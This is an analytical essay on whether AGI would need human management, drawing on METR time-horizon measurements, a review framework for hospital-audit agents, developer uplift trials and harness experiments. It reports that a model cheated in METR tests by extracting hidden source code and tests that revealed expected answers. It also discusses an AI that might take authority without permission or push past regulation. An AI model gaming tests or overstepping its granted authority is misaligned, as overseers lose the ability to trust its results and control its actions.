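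Ruthenis's forecast about mathematics has held up less well. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). That September it disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Ruthenis had listed success on those among the things that would change his mind. These results count against his forecast about mathematics but less clearly against his view of agency, because a famous conjecture comes with a precise goal that somebody else chose. Ruthenis had argued all along that the hard part to check is deciding which conjectures deserve attention.

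### Who supplies the bits

Ruthenis uses "bits" and "optimisation pressure" loosely, but both have more exact versions. In "Measuring Optimization Power" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference and counting how many are at least as good as the actual one. If *M* of *N* outcomes are at least that good, and all *N* are equally likely by chance, the optimisation power is log₂(*N*/*M*) bits, so each extra bit means half as many outcomes are at least as good.

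Suppose the woman booking a trip from Leeds to Lisbon has 1,024 possible itineraries. Her instructions rule out all but 16, and the agent books the best of those. Selecting one itinerary from 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. She supplied log₂(1,024/16) = 6 of them and the agent supplied log₂ 16 = 4. A weaker agent might only cut the 16 down to four and leave her to choose the best one. She would then supply 8 bits and the agent 2, even though the booking is the same.

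Ruthenis thinks users now supply the bits that matter and that an AGI would supply them itself. The finished product looks the same either way, so you can't tell from it who supplied those bits.

Her 6 bits are also of different kinds. Suppose her dates and budget cut the 1,024 itineraries to 64, which is 4 bits, and her reminder to match the hotel nights to the arrival time cuts the 64 to 16, which is 2 more. A better agent would not need the reminder and could supply 6 of the 10 bits itself, but it would still have to ask her which days she is free or look in her calendar.

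The number of bits is a poor guide to hours of management. The total depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, since counting each aeroplane seat separately would add bits without making the task harder. Bits also differ greatly in how much effort they take a person. Typing a spending limit takes two seconds and may rule out half the options, while finding one subtle mistake can take an afternoon and also save only one bit.

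Yudkowsky's formula also gives a lucky guess the same score as a skilled choice with the same result. In "The ground of optimization" (2020), the researcher Alex Flint instead looked at behaviour over time. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a bowl meets this definition because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, so recovery alone is no sign of intelligence. Flint also considered how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands and how easily its target can be changed.

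His definition suggests a practical test. The woman and her agent together would almost certainly recover from a cancelled flight. To find out how much the agent contributes, an experimenter would have to cancel the flight while she is asleep and can't help.

### From managing itself to deploying itself

Even an AI that can do a task without supervision has to be deployed first. David Krueger's *The real AI deploys itself* (2026) argues that such an AI would handle its own deployment too. Krueger considers four things that slow deployment: AI may need practice in the real world, firms have to learn how to integrate it, executives are slow to trust it, and regulation holds it back. He expects all four to keep mattering for the current kind of AI. But enough expert labour can already reduce each of them. That labour is scarce now, and an AI as good as the best scientists, consultants, salespeople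 and lobbyists would make it abundant.

A company selling such an AI could send free AI consultants to work out how a customer should use it, then offer a month's trial of an AI workforce. The AI workers would learn as people do, by shadowing staff and asking questions. Executives who hesitated would see their competitors adopt the AI. Krueger's model for dealing with regulation is Uber, which broke local laws as it expanded. By the time politicians reacted, Uber had customers who did not want to lose it. The profit motive is enough to make this happen, even if the AI never escapes anybody's control.

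This argument is persuasive about integration, where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, but less so about regulation. Drug companies already employ plenty of scientists and lobbyists and still wait years for trials. Regulators, unions and rival firms could also use AI to slow things down. Krueger accepts that labour can add friction as well as remove it, but thinks opponents will be too late because AI companies can use what they build before anyone else. That head start depends on how long a company keeps a system to itself before selling it to everyone, including its opponents.

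Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a reason to expect a new AGI worker to learn its job quickly. In "Foom & Doom 1" (2025), he treats AGI as the ability to figure things out unaided, without having to know them beforehand. His example is a system that starts with no knowledge of cryptocurrency, reads and tries out the code for 24 hours, and ends up ahead of the world's experts. A reader objected that games like chess are unusual in letting a program practise without waiting for the outside world. Byrnes agreed that no AI can know what it has had no way to find out, but he pointed out that it could run hundreds of thousands of experiments at once, which would help with everything except how long the slowest experiment takes.

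Byrnes expects such a system to come from a new kind of AI, perhaps one that a small group builds with few resources and little warning. If so, almost nobody would notice its arrival, but its later effects would be obvious to everyone.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses similar reasoning to explain why current models have not done more. In 2025 he argued that their great weakness is not learning on the job. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next beginner. Written advice alone would never be enough. In December 2025 he added that people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for the models' missing abilities. He argued that a true digital worker would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a firm's files within minutes and share what other copies had learned. Patel concludes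 that if firms are holding back, it is because the models cannot do the job.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the same firms' hesitation to the firms' circumstances rather than the models' ability. One way to test the two explanations is to compare firms that have the same model but face different obstacles. Anthropic's staff have every reason and permission to use Claude, and the company says Claude writes 80% of its code, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). If comparable software firms with the same model use it far less, ability cannot be the whole explanation. A comparison with hospitals would be less informative, since programming suits the models unusually well.

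In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in the form of a "drop-in remote worker". He expected firms to need tedious workflow changes to use the weaker models that came before it, but hardly any to use the worker. It might therefore arrive while firms were still installing the earlier models, and AI use would then jump suddenly, which he called a "sonic boom" effect.

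A reader of Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026) thought Aschenbrenner had done "pretty darn well" for such specific predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. The sudden jump is harder to grade because it is due only once the drop-in worker exists.

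Commercial use has grown fast. 80,000 Hours put the growth of Anthropic's revenue at an annualised 8,400%, doubling about every eight weeks, and noted that at this rate it would equal the whole world's GDP in 2028. The growth started from a small base, and no such trend can last long. The same discussion of Harris's evaluation mentions revenue of about $20 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world's office workers earn. Much of the excitement has been about programming products like Claude Code, which surround the model with scaffolding. Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to overtake this tedious approach. So far, revenue has risen very steeply, but there is no clear sign that firms have stopped having to adapt.

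### What a manager supplies

These writers all compare AGI with an excellent employee, and excellent employees have managers. A manager supplies at least four things: goals, local knowledge, authority and checks. Greater ability substitutes for some of these much better than for others.

In the Lisbon example, the dates and budget are the goals. An able assistant needs fewer instructions because it can guess the obvious ones and ask good questions about the rest. But it cannot settle what its employer wants when she hasn't decided. Even chief executives, who need as little help as anyone, have a board that decides whether the company should grow or pay out its profits.

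Local knowledge is everything about a workplace that an outsider could not know, such as which customer always pays late. A commenter on *A Bear Case* proposed a test of how much a job involves. Suppose Alice is halfway through a long task and her firm replaces her with Bob, a bright newcomer. The longer Bob would need to catch up, the more local knowledge the task requires. The commenter expected language models to manage tasks that Bob could take over after a short talk and a look at Alice's notes, but to struggle with tasks that would take him months to pick up. Ruthenis considered this much the same as his own point about losing the thread.

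Byrnes's system would catch up much better than Bob, as long as people let it read the files and speak to the staff, though even Krueger's AI needs some training on the job. This part of management should therefore shrink as systems become more capable, and shrink further if they remember what they learn.

Authority is different, because somebody has to grant it. Byrnes has elsewhere compared AGI to skilled, enterprising immigrants, who find their own place in an economy that nobody redesigned for them. But even an excellent immigrant surgeon may end up driving a taxi if she has no licence. An AI could argue for more authority, and Krueger expects it to argue well. It could also take authority without asking, in which case it would receive less management but still need about as much as before.

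Checks partly compensate for mistakes, and better systems make fewer mistakes, but the improvement may be uneven. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts time horizons for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects that by the end of 2026, AI will complete such tasks half of the time even when they would take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, it expects a horizon of only hours or days.

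What matters most to a manager is how much effort it takes to check the work. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success. Four attempts then give about a 94% chance that at least one is good (1 − 0.5⁴). If an automatic test can pick out a good one, nobody needs to supervise the work, but if a person has to read all four, that may take her longer than the time she saved by delegating.

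Other checks guard against deception rather than incompetence. Companies hire outside auditors even when their accountants are excellent, because the accountants might have reasons to mislead them. An AI that never made mistakes would need similar checks if its goals might differ from its owner's.

Ruthenis is therefore most convincing in arguing that AGI would need less assistance, but he gives little reason to expect that it would need less supervision. A firm might save human labour by having another AGI do some of the supervising, but the firm's owners would still have to decide what both AGIs were for and what they were allowed to do.

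### Whether the claim is true by definition

If "actual AGI" just means AI that needs no management, then the claim that AGI would need none is trivially true and predicts nothing about any future product. Several of these arguments come close to defining it this way. Krueger says that real AI would, "by definition", learn from experiments as efficiently as top scientists. The commentators who announced AGI in December 2025 cited reduced supervision as their evidence. In a footnote to *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis offers alternative terms for what he means to anyone who insists on calling current models AGI, and the first is "autonomous AI".

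A commenter made a related complaint, that Ruthenis's list of things that would change his mind amounted to agreeing that models were AGI once they were AGI. Besides the Millennium problems, the list included models that play an unfamiliar video game competently without special training, agents that write a massive codebase for a new problem without hand-holding, and competent people taking direction from models about business or research. Ruthenis called the objection a "valid complaint" and said he had only wanted to show that he could be wrong.

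He gives a better defence in a comment of September 2025, where he defines AGI by how a system works inside. He imagines an infinitely large flowchart that lists the right action for every possible series of observations. It would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but he would not call it one. An enormous but finite flowchart would be a poor imitation, and a smaller one would be worse. He thinks language models are like these finite flowcharts, and that no company can afford a model big enough to hide the difference.

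On this definition, the claim about management is a real prediction that, at any affordable size, only systems with the right internal workings will manage themselves. But nobody can yet say what those workings are, so nobody can check whether a given system has them. If a language model started to run long projects unaided, Ruthenis could keep his definition by calling the model a very good imitation, but the definition would then no longer help anyone predict what a given product will do.

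It also weakens his remark that nobody chatting with both side by side would confuse an AGI with a language model. That holds only while the model's imitation is bad, and he already allows for a good imitation, since he gives a 20% chance that such models will transform or destroy the world.

The simplest fix is to define AGI without mentioning independence and then measure how much management it needs. For example, a system could qualify if, given clear instructions and all the relevant documents, it does as well as professionals across most kinds of intellectual work. Such a system might still need somebody to prepare those instructions every morning, and researchers could then test whether it does.

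### Observations that would count for and against it

For the view that current models lack something that AGI would have, the most telling evidence would be a mismatch between scores and help. It would favour Ruthenis if:

- models did better and better on tests while users went on making as many corrections per task of the same length;
- agents failed mainly when a task became unfamiliar, even if it was short, and coped with long tasks of a familiar kind;
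- agents rarely recovered from disturbances that their developers had not foreseen;
- a new type of system appeared that worked well with almost no scaffolding, and its users noticed the difference at once.

A steady fall in the help people give language models, from one model to the next and without any break, would count against Ruthenis's view. It would suggest that self-management is a matter of degree and that AGI need not feel different in kind. In 2023 Ruthenis described a demanding test in which an AI writing analytical software discovers that it needs some mathematics nobody has worked out. It recognises the gap instead of covering it up, develops the theory, deals with the further problems this raises, and delivers a program that works. He would require models to do this routinely, in most fields, with no more preparation than it took to get an essay out of GPT-4.

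A system that matched professionals at most intellectual work but still needed constant explanation and correction would count even more against his claim, since it would have general ability without being able to manage itself.

The claim that AGI would deploy itself needs its own evidence. If an AI could do whole jobs unaided and firms were still slow to adopt it, that would count against Krueger, Patel and Aschenbrenner, but not against Ruthenis's view of management. Fast adoption by firms that had not changed how they work would support the first three. Fast adoption after years of preparation would be harder to interpret, because either more capable AI or the preparation could explain it.

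## Experiments on how much agents can do without help

The most direct way to find out how much management an agent needs is to give it a task, leave it alone and check the result at the end. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run the best-known experiments of this kind. The length of task that agents can finish alone in those experiments has grown very fast, but the tasks are of a particular kind, and the headline figures are based on a 50% success rate.

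### How METR measures a time horizon

METR assembled 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the shortest amount to looking up a fact online. METR paid skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyses METR's data, describes how METR set each task's length. People typically made about four attempts at a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

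The agent then gets the same instructions and tools, and nobody helps it once it has started. It makes six separate runs at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR plots the agent's success rate against the time people needed, and fits a curve that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

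Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *p* is the agent's chance of success, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds drops each time *t* doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the odds are 4 to 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

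This pattern makes retries less useful than they look. Suppose that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success per attempt on the mixed third. Four attempts would then produce a success on about 65% of all the tasks. The figure would be 94% if every task had that 50% chance, but GPT-5 fails some tasks on every attempt, and somebody has to help with those or take them over.

### The newest figures

GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.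 The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. A blog post from earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

Even forecasters who follow the measurements closely have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she had decided that this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, months before the end of the year.

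But the long horizons are much less precise than the short ones. Cotra gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that suite. The November version adds longer tasks, but their human times are estimates too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of METR's November report that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

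Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffolding. Cheating also matters for management, because an automatic test saves a person from reading the work only if the agent can't fool it. METR's own staff had to read suspicious runs before they could score them.

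In September, Huxiu reported different figures for Astra without naming a source. It put the model's horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. METR has not confirmed these figures, and they are probably wrong. Twelve hours is METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and is well short of the working week that The Information reported for Astra. Huxiu may have attributed an older model's numbers to Astra, although some of the gap could come from the change of tasks.

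### What happens when half is not good enough

GPT-5's time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports confirmed figures from METR's evaluation, which put the model's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Going from 137 minutes to 25 means halving the task length about 2.45 times. Over that range, the odds of success rise from even to 4 to 1, so their logarithm rises by ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives β ≈ 0.57, the rise in log-odds per halving.

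A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. Reaching that rate therefore requires halving the task length about 5.2 times, from 137 minutes to roughly four.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task GPT-5 could do, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4 minutes (extrapolated) |
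| 99% | 99 to 1 | half a minute (extrapolated) |

The last three rows extend METR's curve beyond the success rates that METR reports, and they may well be too generous. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, cutting a 25-minute task down to four minutes barely makes it easier, and GPT-5 might reach 95% only on tasks of less than two minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

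How much work is left for people also depends on the success rate they need. Someone with a reliable automatic test can give GPT-5 a two-hour task and discard the failures. Without such a test, a person who needs 95% success must either check every result and repair the half that fail, or divide the job into pieces short enough for the agent to get right. Dividing the job is itself assistance, and it doesn't remove the need to check. If a two-hour job is split into 30 four-minute pieces, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is about 21%, so the person would still have to check the pieces as they came in.

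METR has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, GPT-5's four minutes at 95% would grow to an hour after about four doublings, which take some fourteen months at the current pace. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the best models of late 2026 might already have reached an hour on tasks like METR's. The figures in Huxiu's article, if they are correct for any model, point to much slower progress at 95%. The same calculation turns 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% into about five minutes at 95%, hardly better than GPT-5, even though the 50% horizon is five times as long. A model can evidently get much better at long tasks it sometimes completes without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

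### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on work assigned by their own staff, and these are much lower than the rates on METR's tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI released *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents speed up its research and where they remain uneven. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's tasks suggest a week.

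The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from benchmarks. The benchmark-based estimate for the best models at the start of September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon on its real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when Naam matched the models, which is a fairer comparison. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

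Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong, but it is more likely that they are right about tidy tasks and that people have applied them to untidy ones. His benchmark figures are also conversions from a general index of AI ability, not direct measurements by METR. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection he answers in an addendum, and this could greatly lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%, and even an excellent one would appear to have almost no 80% horizon. Researchers probably also give agents harder problems as models improve, which would hold the success rate down.

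Even so, a like-for-like ratio of more than 30 is too large to ignore. Thane Ruthenis's account of language models predicts this sort of mismatch, where scores climb but people using the models for real work still have to step in. The mismatch does not show that the agents are useless, since some OpenAI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day on them.

### Tests of whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete pieces of paid work. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the Center for AI Safety launched it in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation, and gave agents the same briefs and files. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent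 met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, which partly explains the low score. METR's curve for GPT-5, which came out two months before the index, predicts about an 11% chance of success on a software task that long. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from the kind of work, much of it visual, and from evaluators who wanted a finished product instead of a passed test. The 2.5% describes the agents of 2025 and is not a limit on the much stronger models of late 2026.

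OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on two more recent tests of agents, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. OpenAI calls Astra state of the art in computer use and professional work, but a model can lead a difficult test and still fail most of it, so this ranking is little help in judging how much management Astra needs. OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an agent operates a computer, are more informative. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra was much faster but only moderately more reliable, and anyone relying on it would still have to find and fix its failures on more than a quarter of the tasks. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, so its failures on OSWorld 2.0 are unlikely to come from a general inability to handle anything new.

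### How much review a system needs

In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI proposed a way to calculate how much human help would turn an unreliable agent into a reliable service, which none of these tests measures. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a firm rarely needs an agent to work completely alone, but does need the agent and its human reviewers together to be right often enough, at a cost the firm can bear. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

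Their demonstration uses audits of hospital records. In one type of case, the agent has to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the time of the scan, work out the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove), follow the later readings and check whether the patient was already on dialysis. It then gives a verdict, cites its evidence and states its confidence. It may also answer that the data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous.

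READY runs the agent on a set of such cases and scores the results. It then compares rules for deciding which verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. A simple rule would send every verdict for which the agent's stated confidence falls below a certain level. READY looks for the rule with the lowest total cost among those under which the agent and reviewers together reach the target reliability. It then freezes that rule and tests it on cases it has not yet used. The system qualifies only if these new cases give good statistical evidence that it meets the target.

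Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, a difference too small to matter to a buyer. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher score would have to review about a third more cases.

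A simpler example shows where such a difference can come from. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, the firm needs 95, and a reviewer corrects every mistake she sees. She has to catch 15 of the 20 mistakes. If the agent expresses the same confidence in every answer, she can only pick cases at random and will have to read about 75 of them. A second agent also gets 80 right, but 15 of its 20 mistakes are among the 25 answers in which it expresses the least confidence. She only has to read those 25. A third agent gets 90 right but, like the first, expresses the same confidence in every answer. She has to read about 50 cases to catch 5 of its 10 mistakes. The second agent therefore needs half as much review as the third, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

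The published review shares are larger than this kind of calculation would give. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would on average be enough to raise it from 72.8% to 76%. The published shares are probably larger because the statistical test requires a margin, and perhaps because the reviewers also make mistakes. The shares depend on the study's rules and on a target that many hospitals would consider too low, so the comparison between the two systems is more useful than either share.

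This kind of review is mostly assistance, so agents should need less of it as they become more accurate or better at judging their own work. A hospital rule that a clinician must sign every audit would be supervision, and would not shrink as agents improved.

An agent can also save work by recognising what it doesn't know before it starts. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a person changing careers wanted a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Astra needed more help if we only count interruptions, but answering one short question is much less trouble than rebuilding a site for the wrong industry. OpenAI chose this single example, but it illustrates why hours of uninterrupted work are a poor measure of independence.

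### Developers with and without AI

METR has also tested the opposite arrangement, in which a person stays in charge and uses AI as a tool. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models of the time. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

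Much of the lost time went on managing the AI, which meant writing prompts, waiting, reading the suggestions and cleaning up the code. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. The tools have changed so much that the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much an AI system helps them, whether they are enthusiasts or sceptics like Ruthenis.

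METR repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR did not trust these numbers, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger.

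The method had run into trouble because people found the tools so useful that they refused to work without them, even for pay. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to an alternative, which is to automatically analyze transcripts from coding agents and estimate how much time the agents save. This doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it still requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it.

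### What the tests leave out

METR rejects the claim that its time-horizon graph shows AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often post the graph as evidence for that claim. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can score, so that both people and agents would have a fair chance. The people it timed had no prior context for the tasks. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a contractor could do in two hours, and somebody who knew the project might need far less time. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

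In most jobs, deciding what to do is part of the work. The November update includes some tasks of this kind, and the models did badly at them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that progress is uneven, was not surprised but welcomed the more creative tests. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and people also disagree about what makes philosophy good. But designing useful evaluations is a normal part of a METR researcher's job, and models that could finish a week's worth of programming failed at it.

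Almost all of METR's tasks also leave out other people. The agent never has to find out that a colleague is using the same file, persuade a supplier to deliver early or notice that a client's instructions contradict what she said last week. An agent that can write software for a week might still need a person to do all of that. Its time horizon would not reflect this help, because METR's staff settled the instructions before the agent started.

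These tests also have no real consequences. A failed run only wastes some of METR's computing time. An agent that leaves a customer database half updated gets the same score of zero as one that deletes it, though a business would need to watch the second agent far more closely. READY lets a firm limit both the number and the severity of failures, but someone first has to list what could go wrong and rate how bad it would be.

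## Experiments on how much the software around a model matters

Even an agent that finishes one of METR's tasks alone works inside scaffolding, the software people built for it. Thane Ruthenis sees the need for scaffolding as a symptom of what language models lack. If stronger models need less of it, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a plain one should shrink as models improve. Researchers can test this by running each model on the same tasks with both scaffolds.

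But only some scaffolding bears on his claim. Part of it is equipment that any worker needs, such as tools, access to files and a memory of the past hour. Even a very clever agent needs a browser and the traveller's passport details to book the trip to Lisbon. The rest is guidance that makes up for weak judgement, such as a fixed sequence of steps, a template to fill in before acting, a loop that sends failed work back, or an outside check on whether the job is done. A large gain from guidance would be evidence that current models lack something, if it persisted from one generation of models to the next. A large gain from equipment is no such evidence, because an AGI would need equipment too.

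### Astra and the games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to try things out, infer the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

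| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when it ran at maximum effort with its reasoning kept. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra.

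The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is about memory, which is equipment, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats it as a reason to discount the higher score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced the same memory problem in GPT-5.6 Sol that July. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out its plan again each time. Once the history grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Neither setting gave the model a hint about the games, a plan to follow or a second opinion.

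The table fits this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move, as one would expect if it had to work out the game again every time. It did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then worked out more in its notes, which the standard harness keeps. When the harness kept its reasoning, the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score.

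Memory alone isn't enough to win the games. The same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to only 38.3%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the standard harness. Sol scored 7.8% with it, so Astra's 62.7% was already a very large improvement. An elaborate agent system can also make up for a weaker model. Franzen reports that one from NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games in August, before Astra came out.

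Some of the 37-point gap may reflect poor note-taking by the model rather than the limits of the standard harness. That harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, and a worker with good judgement who knew she was about to forget everything would write down what she needed. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so the higher score is the fairer one to compare with theirs.

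### A command line, and then a search plan

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, added tools and guidance to the same models one piece at a time. Their tasks came mostly from public machine-learning competitions, where an agent builds a predictive model from a dataset and can win a medal by matching the best human entrants. At first, the model had to write a complete program without running it or looking at the data, and the only feedback it received was error messages. They then gave it a command line and access to the files, which had by far the largest effect they measured and dramatically improved the results of frontier models.

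Software that guided the model helped much less. Many systems for this kind of work use an outer program to decide which earlier attempt the model should improve next. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four such strategies over 24 hours and found no significant difference between them. They then removed the outer program and let the model run one long session, with a few tools for submitting work and managing background jobs. The model won medals significantly more often this way than under any of the four strategies. Adding helper agents did not improve the results. Three agents that worked in parallel and could message each other had a medal rate of 33%, compared with 56% for one agent alone.

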